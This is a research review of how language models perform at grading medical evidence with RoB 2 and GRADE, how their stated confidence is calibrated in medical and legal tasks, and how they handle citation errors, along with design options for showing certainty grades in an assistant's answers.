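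In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3 on 200 trials in the spring of 2025. Kappa was 0.27 to 0.39 with RoB 1 and only 0.06 to 0.13 with RoB 2. Most of the models were stricter than the human reviewers and found at least "some concerns" in most trials. They also failed to retrieve public trial protocols, even when they correctly identified the registration number.

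People do little better with RoB 2. In *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, Sahu (2026) cites a kappa of 0.16 among experienced reviewers and objects to using published judgments as the correct answers. That objection seems right, because a model that scores 0.13 against such a noisy standard could be about as good as a reviewer or could be making errors that reviewers don't, and the score can't distinguish the two.

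#### Reading the trial and drawing the conclusion

Models seem better at answering the specific questions in RoB 2 than at applying its rules to turn those answers into a verdict. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether ten models' judgments followed from their own answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 98.9% of the time about which conditional questions applied, and 87.6% of its verdicts on individual types of bias matched the ones its answers implied. Only 45% of its full assessments had no inconsistencies, compared with 24% for GPT 5.1.

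If each of the five verdicts in an assessment were consistent 87.6% of the time, about half of all assessments would contain at least one inconsistent verdict.

A simple solution to this problem is to have the model answer the questions and code apply the algorithm. Huang, Tang and colleagues report that enforcing the rules improved accuracy by 2% to 24%, depending on the model. When Xie and colleagues moved some of MetaRigor's coded rules back to the language model, the system detected 2 of 13 high-risk results, down from 9.

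Huang, Lai and colleagues found an even larger gain. For trials where the review asked about sticking to treatment, Claude's accuracy on deviations from treatment rose from 55% to 95% when they applied the algorithm. But the reviewers had rated 19 of those 20 trials as high risk, so answering "high" every time would also have scored 95%.

Huang, Tang and colleagues also report that up to 48% of a model's answers were "blind guesses", meaning that the verdict was right but the supporting quotation didn't match the one the experts had chosen. The figure is high partly because a quotation counted as a match only if it overlapped with the experts' by at least 80%. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 46% to 3% when the cut-off was lowered to 10%, so many of its "guesses" may have come with a partly matching quotation.

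Code can't correct a wrong answer to one of the questions. In the GUIDE tests, an AI agent decided that staff could not have foreseen which treatment the next patient would get, because the report contained the word "sealed". The experts noticed that the report left out other details they needed. Sealing an envelope isn't enough if someone can read the contents by holding it up to a light. Noticing what a report omits is a large part of assessing bias, and a model that looks for supporting text is most likely to make mistakes there.

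### Turning five judgments into one grade

Two domains can reflect the same problem, as inconsistency and imprecision did in the invented cholera example, so the last step takes more than simple subtraction.

MetaRigor handles this by limiting the total deduction to a range. Each domain gets a minimum and a maximum deduction, which are the same unless the case is borderline. Then

lowest total = the largest of the five minimums

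highest total = the sum of the five maximums, but no more than 3

In the cholera example, inconsistency and imprecision would each warrant lowering the grade by exactly one level, so the total reduction could be one or two levels. The language model determines from the reasons whether the two problems overlap, and the code only checks that the model's answer falls within the range. The limits help least when the evidence has the most faults. If all five domains had serious problems, the total could be anything from one to three levels, and the model could assign any grade from moderate to very low.

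Xie and colleagues tested MetaRigor on 100 analyses. It matched the human reference on 80% of the 500 domain judgments, with 99 misses, or about one per analysis. It matched on only 55% of the total deductions. The average error was 0.4 of a level, so most of the wrong totals were probably off by one. When the language model replaced some of the coded rules, agreement fell to 69% for the domains and 46% for the totals.

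Three competing systems, two of them general-purpose agents, got between 31% and 45% of the totals right. A developer who simply gives an agent the GRADE instructions would probably get results closer to theirs. In all these tests the software was given the risk-of-bias judgments and the pooled results. A system starting from the trial reports would have to produce both itself, and any mistakes it made in doing so would add to its rating errors.

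### Sending the disagreements to a person

If software can't grade evidence reliably alone, it may still be able to show people which items need a closer look. Woelfle, Ioannidis and Hemkens tested this in a 2024 study, *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools*, using older models that included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A person and a model rated the same items independently. Their answer stood when they agreed, and any item they disagreed on was deferred for people to settle.

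| Checklist | One person alone | Accuracy where person and model agreed | Deferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISMA (how fully authors report a review) | 89% | 89% to 96% | 25% to 35% |
| AMSTAR (how well they conducted it) | 89% | 91% to 95% | 27% to 30% |
| PRECIS-2 (how closely a trial resembles ordinary care) | 75% | 80% to 86% | 71% to 76% |

The best model scored only 74% on AMSTAR by itself but was still useful as a second opinion. If each item has two possible answers, a person is right on 89% of items, a model is right on 74%, and their errors are unrelated, they would agree on 69% of items and be right on 96% of those. The AMSTAR results are close to these figures. For PRECIS-2, the person and the model disagreed so often that using the model as a second opinion would save hardly any work.

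In GUIDE, two AI agents grade the evidence using GRADE, and experts review the cases where the grades differ. On 12 eye-care questions, the final certainty ratings matched NICE's 86% of the time, compared with 69% without the experts. Agreement on individual criteria ranged from 83% for risk of bias to 92% for imprecision. The experts spent about five minutes per question on their review.

Lin and colleagues present that drop as evidence for the value of human judgment, but the comparison also removed the second agent and the program that looks for disagreements. That left a single agent running on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Some of the 17-point drop may come from losing a second opinion of any kind.

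#### What checking misses

Deferring ratings on which two agents disagree catches errors only if the agents make different ones. When GUIDE updated a NICE recommendation on lenses for cataract patients, its two agents disagreed on 6 of 291 ratings, all of them about indirectness. Their agreement on the other 285 could mean that those ratings were right, or that two similar models made some of the same mistakes. A separate team that updated the recommendation without AI reached broadly similar ratings, which is reassuring.

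The GUIDE update took 192 minutes, including 65 minutes of expert time, while the human team took 23 days. Of 15 eye specialists who didn't know which version was which, 10 agreed with the GUIDE recommendation and 11 with the human one. Fifteen people are too few to show that the two recommendations are equally good, but a large difference in quality seems unlikely.

Asking a person to check the software's answer seems to work less well. In Li and colleagues' test, two clinicians reviewed the model's judgments along with its quotations and explanations. Accuracy rose from about 74% to between 82% and 85%, and neither clinician changed a right answer to a wrong one. But one clinician corrected only 13 of 42 errors and the other 18 of 43, so a clinician's review gives limited assurance that a grade is correct.

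### What someone still has to decide

Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's main developers, is working on an AI tool for rating certainty. In *GRADE Meets AI*, Guyatt (2026) argues that the software will need "major human input" and lists choices that the reviewer must specify and check. The list makes his claim testable, because for each choice one can ask whether software is incapable of making it or whether someone just has to write it down first.

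| Choice on Guyatt's list | How a developer could deal with it |
| --- | --- |
| The patients, treatment, comparison and outcomes | The software drafts them and a person approves |
| Where to get the risk without treatment | A ranked list of sources |
| Whether to assume that all trials estimate the same effect | A default rule |
| How much high-risk evidence lowers the rating | A fixed percentage |
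| Whether the threshold is no effect or a minimal important difference | A default, stated with the grade |
| The minimal important difference for each outcome | A published list, or grades at several values |
| When an estimate is close enough to zero to rate "little or no effect" | A number |
| Which subgroups to examine, and which should benefit more | A dated plan, written before anyone looks at the results |

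Most of these look like settings. Human reviewers often leave them unstated too, and writing them down would make any rater more consistent. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The researchers had several language models apply a 21-item reporting checklist and compared their answers with those of experts. The models and experts disagreed most over vague items and items that depended on the answer to another question. Agreement improved after the researchers rewrote them. But they also limited the items to things that authors could be expected to report explicitly, so part of the gain may have come from removing the need for judgment.

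The minimal important difference depends on what patients value, so it isn't just a software setting. But software can partly avoid choosing it. In the pneumonia example, the evidence keeps its rating at any threshold below 6 deaths per 1,000, the lower end of the confidence interval, and loses a level just above that. A program could report where the rating changes and let the doctor and patient decide whether their own threshold is higher or lower. Software could do this instantly for every outcome, which a guideline panel would find tedious.

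Subgroups are harder to assess because a reviewer is supposed to predict which patients will benefit more before seeing the results, and a language model may have read the results during training. Human experts often know the major trials too, but a model's prediction is still hard to trust unless it comes from a plan that someone wrote before the trials reported.

Default settings are also not enough for choosing the question. For the cataract update, GUIDE's draft included a newer type of lens that the human team also added independently, but it left out costs, which the experts had to put back. A model could easily learn to include costs every time. But the health service must decide whether costs should influence the answer, however capable the software becomes.

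Guyatt thinks that moving from evidence to a recommendation is still well beyond AI. The GUIDE results give him some support, since half of its draft recommendations exactly matched NICE's without experts, compared with 83% with experts. But matching half suggests that the task is not so far beyond AI, and the model used was already old when the paper appeared.

#### Who answers for the grade

Organizations that publish systematic reviews have focused on accountability. In November 2025, Cochrane and three similar bodies issued a joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr et al., 2025). It allows review authors to use AI, with human oversight, if they can show that it won't compromise the review's methods. Authors remain responsible for the result and must declare any AI that makes or suggests judgments, explicitly including ratings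 for single GRADE domains and overall certainty. They should name the tool, its version and the date, explain why it suits the task, and report its limitations.

These rules apply to people who write reviews. They have months to check a grade, and they put their names on it. A doctor who asks an AI assistant about a drug during a night shift doesn't have the time or the trial reports to check a grade. The assistant could still supply most of what the statement requires, including the software version, the thresholds and the reason for each deduction. But it couldn't take responsibility for the grade, so that falls on the doctor unless the developer employs someone to take it.

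## Whether AI assistants' stated certainty follows the evidence

A doctor on a night shift will probably ask the assistant how good the evidence is and go by the answer, because that is quicker than running a separate grading program. In three experiments, language models did badly on such questions, especially when they worked from memory. The confidence they state in their own medical answers is more informative, but even a strong recent model rarely noticed when a question had no good answer. In law, too, language models often pick an authority even when none of the choices fits.

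### Grading a claim from memory

Tayebi Arasteh gave 22 downloadable models 3,093 short clinical claims, without any studies, and asked them to rate the evidence for each as high, moderate, low or very low. Six models gave nearly everything the same grade or didn't follow the answer format. Among the other 16, the typical model matched the assigned grade 22.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Adding two examples of each grade to the prompt didn't help. The models' grades had almost no correlation with the assigned ones, so the mismatch wasn't just a matter of consistently grading one level too high.

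The experiment also tested whether the models contained information about the grade that was missing from their answers. A language model represents each word or word fragment it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. Tayebi Arasteh recorded the activations at the end of each claim and trained a simple formula, called a linear readout, to predict the grade from them. The formula multiplies each number by a weight, adds up a total for each grade and converts the totals into probabilities. After training on 14,425 other claims, it picked the right grade 47.1% of the time.

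It is tempting to conclude that the models know how good the evidence is but don't say so. The control tests suggest something less interesting:

- When Tayebi Arasteh shuffled the grades before training, the readout fell to about chance, so it had found some real pattern.
- A program that only counted words and word fragments did better than the readout. Given a claim with a particular grade and one without it, the word counter ranked them correctly about 79% of the time and the readout about 72%. Combining the two was worse than counting words alone.
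- The claims came from three grading systems. A readout trained on two of them did no better than chance on the third.
- Pushing a model's activations in the direction that the readout associated with stronger evidence changed its stated certainty no more than pushing them in a random direction.

So the readout had mostly learned which words tend to appear in claims with each grade. Its 47% accuracy was also slightly lower than the 48.5% a program would have scored by always answering "low", since 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that grade.

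The grades are a bigger problem. Of the 20,611 graded claims in the collection, 19,870 came from Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database of randomized trials. Tayebi Arasteh ranked these trials by the database's risk-of-bias score and called the top band moderate, the middle band low and the bottom band very low. A trial's grade therefore depended on how the other trials scored, and none could get "high". Under GRADE, evidence from randomized trials starts at high, so a model that answered "high" for a well-run trial could have been applying GRADE sensibly and still been marked wrong. A bare claim that a drug reduced pain also doesn't show how the researchers ran the trial.

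The 22% figure is a good reason not to ask a model of this kind to grade a claim from memory. It is little evidence of how well a model would grade if it had the studies. Tayebi Arasteh also didn't test any closed commercial models.

### A stronger model and better labels

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) tested GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini on questions from 8,533 Cochrane abstracts. An older model, GPT-4o, had written a question, an answer ("yes", "no" or "no evidence") and a label for the quality of the evidence from each abstract. The tested models received only the question.

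GPT-5 answered 67.8% of the questions correctly but matched the quality label on only 38.8%, so it gave the right answer with the wrong label on at least 29%. GPT-4o-mini matched 32.1% of the labels. Random guessing among the five labels would match 20%, but Wang and Chen don't report how common each label was, so always giving the most common one might have done as well as the models.

One of the five labels, "missing", was for abstracts that didn't mention the quality of the evidence. To get those right, a model would have to guess that reviewers had left this out of an abstract it couldn't see. GPT-4o also made mistakes in writing the questions and labels. Wang and Chen checked 100 of its Cochrane items and found 86 fully consistent with the source.

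GPT-5 correctly answered 59% of questions from reviews with fewer than 10 citations and 79% of those from reviews with more than 100. If certainty grades follow the same pattern, a grade given from memory would be least reliable on obscure topics, where a doctor is also least likely to notice a mistake.

In the same study, GPT-4o-mini scored the evidence behind 2,581 American Heart Association recommendations from 1 to 5, and its average scores followed the association's own levels. They were about 4.1 to 4.2 for Level A (several good trials), 3.9 for Level B, and 3.6 to 3.8 for Level C (limited data or expert opinion). But the averages span only about half a point, so a doctor who saw a single score of 4 would learn very little. The model may also have based its scores partly on wording, because the association writes "may be reasonable" for weak recommendations, which probably rest on weaker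 evidence on average.

### Giving the models the studies

An assistant that searches the literature doesn't have to rely on memory. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. The models received the studies that the reviewers had used, in full where the text was open and otherwise as abstracts. Each question asks how an outcome under one treatment compares with the outcome under another, and the models could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

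DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% of its answers correct, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. Models did better when the reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain. They did worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose and often confused with "no difference". This is a serious mistake because "no difference" means that the studies make an important effect unlikely, while "uncertain effect" means that they can't settle the question.

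One question asked whether COVID-19 infections were more common when people at school who had been in contact with an infected person kept attending and tested daily or when they isolated for 10 days. The only trial found 0.96 times as many symptomatic infections with daily testing, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.22. DeepSeek V3 had the full article and answered "no difference". The Cochrane reviewers had called the effect uncertain because the interval was wide and many staff test results were missing. DeepSeek V3 mentioned neither problem, and it used symptomatic infections to answer a question about all infections. In GRADE terms, it overlooked imprecision, risk of bias and indirectness. The other 23 models also got the question wrong.

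#### Would a grading prompt fix it?

In a second prompt, Polzak and colleagues told the models to summarize each article, describe its design and population, grade it using a table of evidence levels, and then answer the question from their summaries. The models still did worse on weaker evidence. Accuracy rose for the five worst models but fell for several of the best, including by nearly 20% for DeepSeek V3.

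The experiment shows that a short instruction to consider the quality of evidence isn't enough to improve an assistant, but leaves open whether a full GRADE procedure would help. The table used in the experiment mostly ranked types of study, from systematic reviews of randomized trials down to expert opinion, and the models applied it to one article at a time. GRADE rates all the evidence on an outcome together and requires a judgment about each domain. DeepSeek V3 may also have lost accuracy because its summaries left out details needed for the final answer.

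The researchers also left most of what GRADE adds out of the answer key. They labeled a conclusion "lower" whether the reviewers had written that a treatment "reduces" the outcome or that it "may reduce" it. They discarded a question as ambiguous when the reviewers reported a difference but said they were very uncertain about it. MedEvidence therefore tests whether models recognize when reviewers reached no conclusion, but not whether models can tell high-certainty evidence from low-certainty evidence.

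DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, and 41% when none did. This suggests that it mostly repeats what the studies report, but the gap also partly reflects how the researchers set up the test. They decided whether each study agreed by asking DeepSeek V3 the question with only that study to read. When every study counted as agreeing, the model had already answered the question correctly from each one alone, so a high score was to be expected.

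#### The newest evidence

No one seems to have published a repeat of these three experiments on GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so the results above may not hold for the best models. The closest late-2026 test is *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026), which evaluated GPT-6 Sol in September. In one part, the model read 500 research abstracts without their conclusions and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to each study's question. It got 78.2% right, about the same as one human annotator. But it chose "maybe" for only 25.5% of the 55 questions where that was the right answer.

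People can reasonably disagree about when an abstract warrants a "maybe", so nobody should expect a perfect score. But the model erred in the same direction as the 2025 models in MedEvidence, which suggests that better general ability hasn't removed the problem.

### How researchers measure model confidence

Researchers measure model confidence in three main ways.

Researchers can ask an AI assistant to state its confidence as a number. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, lists several prompts. One asks for a percentage, while another warns that confident mistakes will be penalized. Others ask for the three most likely answers with a probability for each, ask about confidence separately after the model has answered, or ask for a phrase expressing confidence, which the researchers convert into a number. *Just how sure are you?*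 (2026) calls stated confidence the most practical method because it doesn't require access to the model's internals, but notes that the numbers are poorly calibrated without further training.

Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times. If it recommends the same drug in eight of ten attempts, its confidence is put at 80%. This takes more computation and measures only consistency, so a model that has learned an outdated dose may repeat it in all ten attempts and score 100%.

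The third method uses token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or word fragment. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability it gave to "B". This works less well in free text, because the probability is split between phrases that mean the same thing, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also points out that researchers can't use this method on closed commercial models. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho did request token probabilities for GPT-6 Sol, but the data were incomplete.

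Decision models, a newer kind of system, choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each one, without writing any text. One example is Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026.

All of these methods measure how sure a model is of its answer, not how good the evidence is.

### Calibration on medical questions

To summarize calibration in one number, researchers usually sort the answers into ten groups by stated confidence. In each group they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring its direction. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

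calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A second measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence assigned at random would score 50%. The table shows both measures for GPT-6 Sol and a much smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, which *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested on diagnostic cases.

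| Model and questions | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Right answer ranked higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol, exam questions | 83% | 97% | 0.15 | 80% |
| GPT-6 Sol, research abstracts | 78% | 92% | 0.14 | 73% |
| GPT-6 Sol, difficult diagnoses | 82% | 91% | 0.08 | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, diagnostic cases | 94% | 78% | 0.15 | 88% |

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-4.1 nano, in the first and last rows, have the same calibration error, but GPT-6 Sol's confidence was too high and GPT-4.1 nano's was too low. A buyer who compared only the calibration errors would miss this difference, which matters a lot for safety. GPT-4.1 nano's 88% should also carry little weight, because the model got only about seven of its 108 scored cases wrong.

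*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that a medical model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, and attributes this to training methods that make models more confident as well as more accurate. GPT-6 Sol's results suggest that this view is now too pessimistic. The model's stated confidence was too high, but its more confident answers were more likely to be right. On the exam questions, the most confident 53% of its answers were 94% accurate. Answers with a stated confidence between 80% and 90% were right only 41% of the time, so a developer could greatly improve the confidence display by replacing the model's numbers with measured success rates.

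#### Questions without a good answer

GPT-6 Sol got 237 of the 1,373 exam questions wrong, and gave 180 of those wrong answers a confidence of at least 90%. More than 60% of all its errors (148) were on questions whose right answer was "I don't know or cannot answer". The exam had 162 such questions, including malformed ones and some about an organ that doesn't exist, and GPT-6 Sol chose that option for only 14 of them (8.6%).

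On the remaining 1,211 questions, GPT-6 Sol was right about 93% of the time, so its average confidence there can't have been more than about seven points too high. Most of its overconfidence seems to come from failing to detect questions that have no answer. Doctors rarely ask about imaginary organs, but they do ask about drug combinations that nobody has studied. Testing the assistant only on questions with known answers would make it look much better calibrated than it is.

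Decision models don't solve this. Jev chose "I don't know" for 10.5% of those 162 questions. Its calibration error on the whole exam was 0.06, much lower than GPT-6 Sol's, but its confidence was no better at showing which answers a doctor could accept. The half of its answers it was most confident in were 94% accurate, like GPT-6 Sol's. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models on 15 medical datasets and found that most had trouble recognizing when the right answer was missing from the list.

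Du and colleagues also asked the same questions in different formats. When they asked a separate yes-or-no question about each option, the language model Qwen3.8-27B changed its answer 17% of the time, and Jev did so 7% to 8% of the time. If the answer depends on the format, any confidence figure attached to it probably does too.

#### Other models and other questions

Results for GPT-6 Sol may not apply to its competitors. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested several companies' models on general questions. The older GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the standard version of the test and mildly overconfident on a harder one. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could identify who wrote a piece of text. Anthropic's Claude models were underconfident,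 while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43% confidence and was right 5% of the time. These tests weren't medical, but they suggest that overconfidence depends on how a developer trains a model.

Medical tests of older models are just as mixed. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) used medical questions with missing information and found GPT-5 slightly underconfident and GPT-4o overconfident. Mistral, a smaller open model, was right about half the time with confidence close to 100%. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) used patients' photos of skin problems. Three models rated their confidence in their first diagnosis at 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 on average, and the ratings barely differed between cases dermatologists found easy and those they found hard, which makes them useless for deciding which patients to refer.

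Calibration may not carry over from exam questions to patients either. *MedJev* (2026) describes a decision model that was well calibrated on tests of medical knowledge but had substantial calibration error when predicting outcomes for individual patients. Its developers recommend recalibrating it locally or training it further, depending on the task. To do that, a hospital would need its own records of patient outcomes.

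### False and unsupported citations in law

Lawyers care most about whether a citation is real and supports the point. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites the best-known test of commercial legal research tools, by Magesh and colleagues, which included tools from Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis (*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, 2026). These tools search a legal database before answering, and vendors had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations, but they gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. In a separate study, general-purpose models did so at least 58% of the time.

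Those results came out in 2025, and there seems to be no comparable public test of the tools lawyers use now. Newer models aren't necessarily better. Demir cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations didn't consistently fall, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from 2024.

A public database listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 of the matters, someone cited a real authority for a point it doesn't support. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should test whether the authority supports the claim in the right jurisdiction, court and period. That seems right, since a real and accurately quoted case is useless if a higher court has overruled it.

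#### Can a model check the citations?

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took correct citations from court opinions and briefs and altered some of them. When Verma substituted an unrelated case, models noticed at least 93% of the time. When only the page number was wrong, they did much worse, although they had the text of the cited page in front of them. They tended to accept a page if it was on the right topic. These are some of the results for court opinions:

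| Model | Wrong pages caught | Correct citations flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 60% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 4% |

Suppose a firm checks 1,000 citations, of which 50 (an invented figure) have the wrong page. Claude Opus 4.6 would flag 18 of the wrong citations and about 39 correct ones. GPT-5.4 would flag 30 of the wrong citations and about 124 correct ones. A lawyer using either model would still have to read the sources. A few of the pages labeled wrong may have supported the point, because legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

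In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) let models look up sources while checking 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score of 55.0% implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

#### When no authority fits

Demir tested whether models recognize when none of the answers offered for a legal question is correct. Each of the 5,314 items was a passage from a US court opinion that cited a case, with the description of that case's holding (what the court decided) removed. Models had to choose the missing holding from five options or answer "none of these". In 1,670 items, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was correct.

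When the right answer was missing, six language models still picked a holding in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini) of items. Even the recent Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 81%. Jev did so in 30%, but it also answered "none" for 26% of the items that included the right holding. The six language models were small or inexpensive, and Demir used their lowest reasoning settings, so the companies' strongest models might do better.

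Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong holding on 18.4% of items. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model agreed, that share fell to 9.4%, but the share of items that people had to review unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

### Stated confidence in legal answers

If models gave lower confidence to bad citations, lawyers would know which ones to read first. The few existing tests suggest they don't.

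Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three free models which article of a data-protection law covers a given matter. The models were right 94% to 100% of the time on direct questions about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, but only 7% to 40% of the time on the newer Saudi law, whether the questions were in English or Arabic. Their average confidence was 95% for correct answers and 91% for false citations. This gap is so small that any confidence cut-off strict enough to remove most of the false citations would also remove most of the correct ones. Alrajeh recommends looking up each article in the official text, which would catch nearly all of the false citations.

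*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) counted wrong answers given with a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10. These made up 31.7% of all cases for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. This measure combines accuracy with confidence, so a tool that always stated high confidence and was wrong 6.7% of the time could get the same score as one that was wrong far more often but usually stated lower confidence.

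These tests mostly cover citations and questions with known answers. None tests a forecast of what a court would decide, like the one in a tax opinion. Researchers could test this by having a model read the briefs in pending cases and estimate each side's chance of winning, then comparing those estimates with the rulings. Disputes that settle would be missing from the results, as they are with tax opinions.

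## Ways to put certainty grades into an assistant's answers

Language models are poor at grading evidence from memory, so developers have to decide where an assistant's grades will come from. The assistant could repeat a grade that a guideline panel or review team has published. It could compute a new grade from studies it retrieves, or report how likely its own answer is to be right. Or it could use separate fields to show the evidence grade, how well the sources support the answer, and how confident the model is.

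The physician asking about antibiotics for probable septic shock gets quite different answers depending on the design, and so does the lawyer asking whether the other side can demand a client's chatbot conversations.

### Repeating a published grade

The assistant would find a guideline that covers the patient, copy the recommendation and its rating, and name the panel, the scale and the date. The physician might read: "Give antibiotics within the hour. The 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign panel firmly recommends this but rates the certainty of the evidence very low on the GRADE scale."

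This is honest only if the rating covers this claim and this patient. If the physician adds that the patient isn't in shock and may not have sepsis, neither the one-hour target nor its rating applies. If the patient is nine years old, a guideline for adults doesn't cover them. The assistant could still mention the guideline, but would have to say that its rating is for adults.

Ratings also go out of date, as the one for corticosteroids in septic shock did, so the assistant should look them up each time. Even a current guideline may predate an important trial.

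Many questions have no published grade, and a language model may supply one anyway, since even GPT-6 Sol rarely detected when an exam question had no good answer. It would be safer for ordinary code to take the grade from a database of published ratings and leave the space blank if there is no match. This would prevent invented grades, but the model would still have to choose the matching entry and could misapply a grade.

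The assistant would have no rating to give the lawyer, because nobody publishes ratings of how likely a court is to protect chatbot conversations. It could copy the citator flags for *Heppner* and *Warner*, but those only show how later courts treated each case. To answer honestly, it would have to say that no published rating exists and then describe the rulings.

### Computing a new grade

The assistant would define the question, choose a threshold, search for studies, pool the results and apply GRADE's rules, then give the reason for each deduction. For the one-hour target, most studies compare patients who happened to get antibiotics sooner with patients who got them later. Such evidence starts at low certainty, and a single deduction, perhaps because the studies disagree, would lower it to very low. The assistant might therefore reach the panel's rating independently.

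But a rating of "very low" isn't enough for a physician to decide what to do. The panel recommended the one-hour target despite that rating, and software that computes only the certainty can't make that judgment. It would have to copy the recommendation or leave the decision to the physician.

An incomplete search can raise the certainty grade. Reviewers lowered their certainty rating for the two-year results of the cholera vaccine Shanchol because the trials in Kolkata and Dhaka disagreed. An assistant that found only the Kolkata trial would report that the vaccine prevented 76% of cases and would have no reason to lower the grade for disagreement. Review teams try to find every relevant trial, while a search tool normally returns the few documents closest to the question. Users therefore need to know how the assistant searched and how many studies it found.

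Readers also need to know whether a person or software produced the grade, because software's grades still often differ from those of human raters. "GRADE: moderate" suggests that a panel assigned the rating, so the label on a software-produced grade should name the product and its version. The GRADE Working Group hasn't yet approved its own planned tool, GRADErater.

A grade computed by software is most useful where no published grade exists. For example, someone asking about the newer cholera vaccine Euvichol-Plus would at least see that the trials tested a different vaccine, Shanchol, and whether the software lowered the grade by a level for that reason.

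Law has no accepted procedure for grading certainty that a developer could program into an assistant. A developer could write one that checks whether there is a binding decision, whether courts conflict, how closely the facts match and how later courts have treated the decision. For the lawyer's client, the rulings conflict and the facts only partly match, because the client used a consumer tool, as in *Heppner*, but has a lawyer, unlike the litigant in *Warner*. That description is useful, but turning it into "low" or "40%" would add a grade that nobody has tested. A two-to-one split in the rulings doesn't mean the client has a two-in-three chance of protection.

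### Reporting the chance of being right

The developer would collect questions like the ones users ask, have experts mark the assistant's answers, and group the answers by type and stated confidence. With each new answer, the user would then see the measured success rate for the group it belongs to. The physician might see, "The assistant described the guideline correctly in 95% of similar test questions."

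The wording has to make clear what the 95% applies to, or the physician may read it as the chance that the antibiotics will work. The test also has to be large. If experts marked 100 answers and 95 were right, the true rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. With 950 out of 1,000, the range narrows to between about 93% and 96%. A developer who wanted separate figures for 30 specialties would need up to 30,000 marked answers, and would have to repeat much of the work for each new model.

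A good average can also hide bad results on unusual questions. An assistant that was right on 98% of 900 common questions and 68% of 100 rare ones would score 95% overall. A doctor with a rare question, who probably needs a warning most, would see the same 95% as everyone else.

The developer could measure how often the assistant describes a ruling correctly. Nobody has a comparable record of its predictions about whether courts will protect chatbot conversations, because only a few courts have ruled on the question. If the assistant told the lawyer that a conversation was "70% likely to be protected", it would be giving an untested forecast in the same format as a measured success rate.

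### Showing separate fields

The remaining design keeps these judgments apart. The success rates below are invented.

| Field | Antibiotics for probable septic shock | The client's chatbot conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | Give them within the hour (firm recommendation) | Stop using the chatbot for this, and prepare to argue for protection |
| Evidence or authority | Very low certainty (panel's rating, 2026) | Trial-level rulings conflict, and none binds other courts |
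| Source support | Quoted passage covers adults with septic shock | Quoted passage from *Warner* concerns someone without a lawyer |
| Model confidence | 95% on tested questions about guidelines | 90% on tested descriptions of rulings, no figure for the outcome |

The next step depends on both the strength of the evidence and how closely the quoted passage matches the claim. If the evidence is strong but the passage doesn't quite match, the user should open the source. If the passage matches exactly but the evidence is very weak, rereading the passage won't help much, and the physician would do better to look at why the panel still recommends the treatment.

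Each field can still be wrong in its own way. Source support may be the hardest to automate in law, since the models Verma tested missed many wrong page citations. It is safer for the assistant to show the cited passage than to label the citation "verified".

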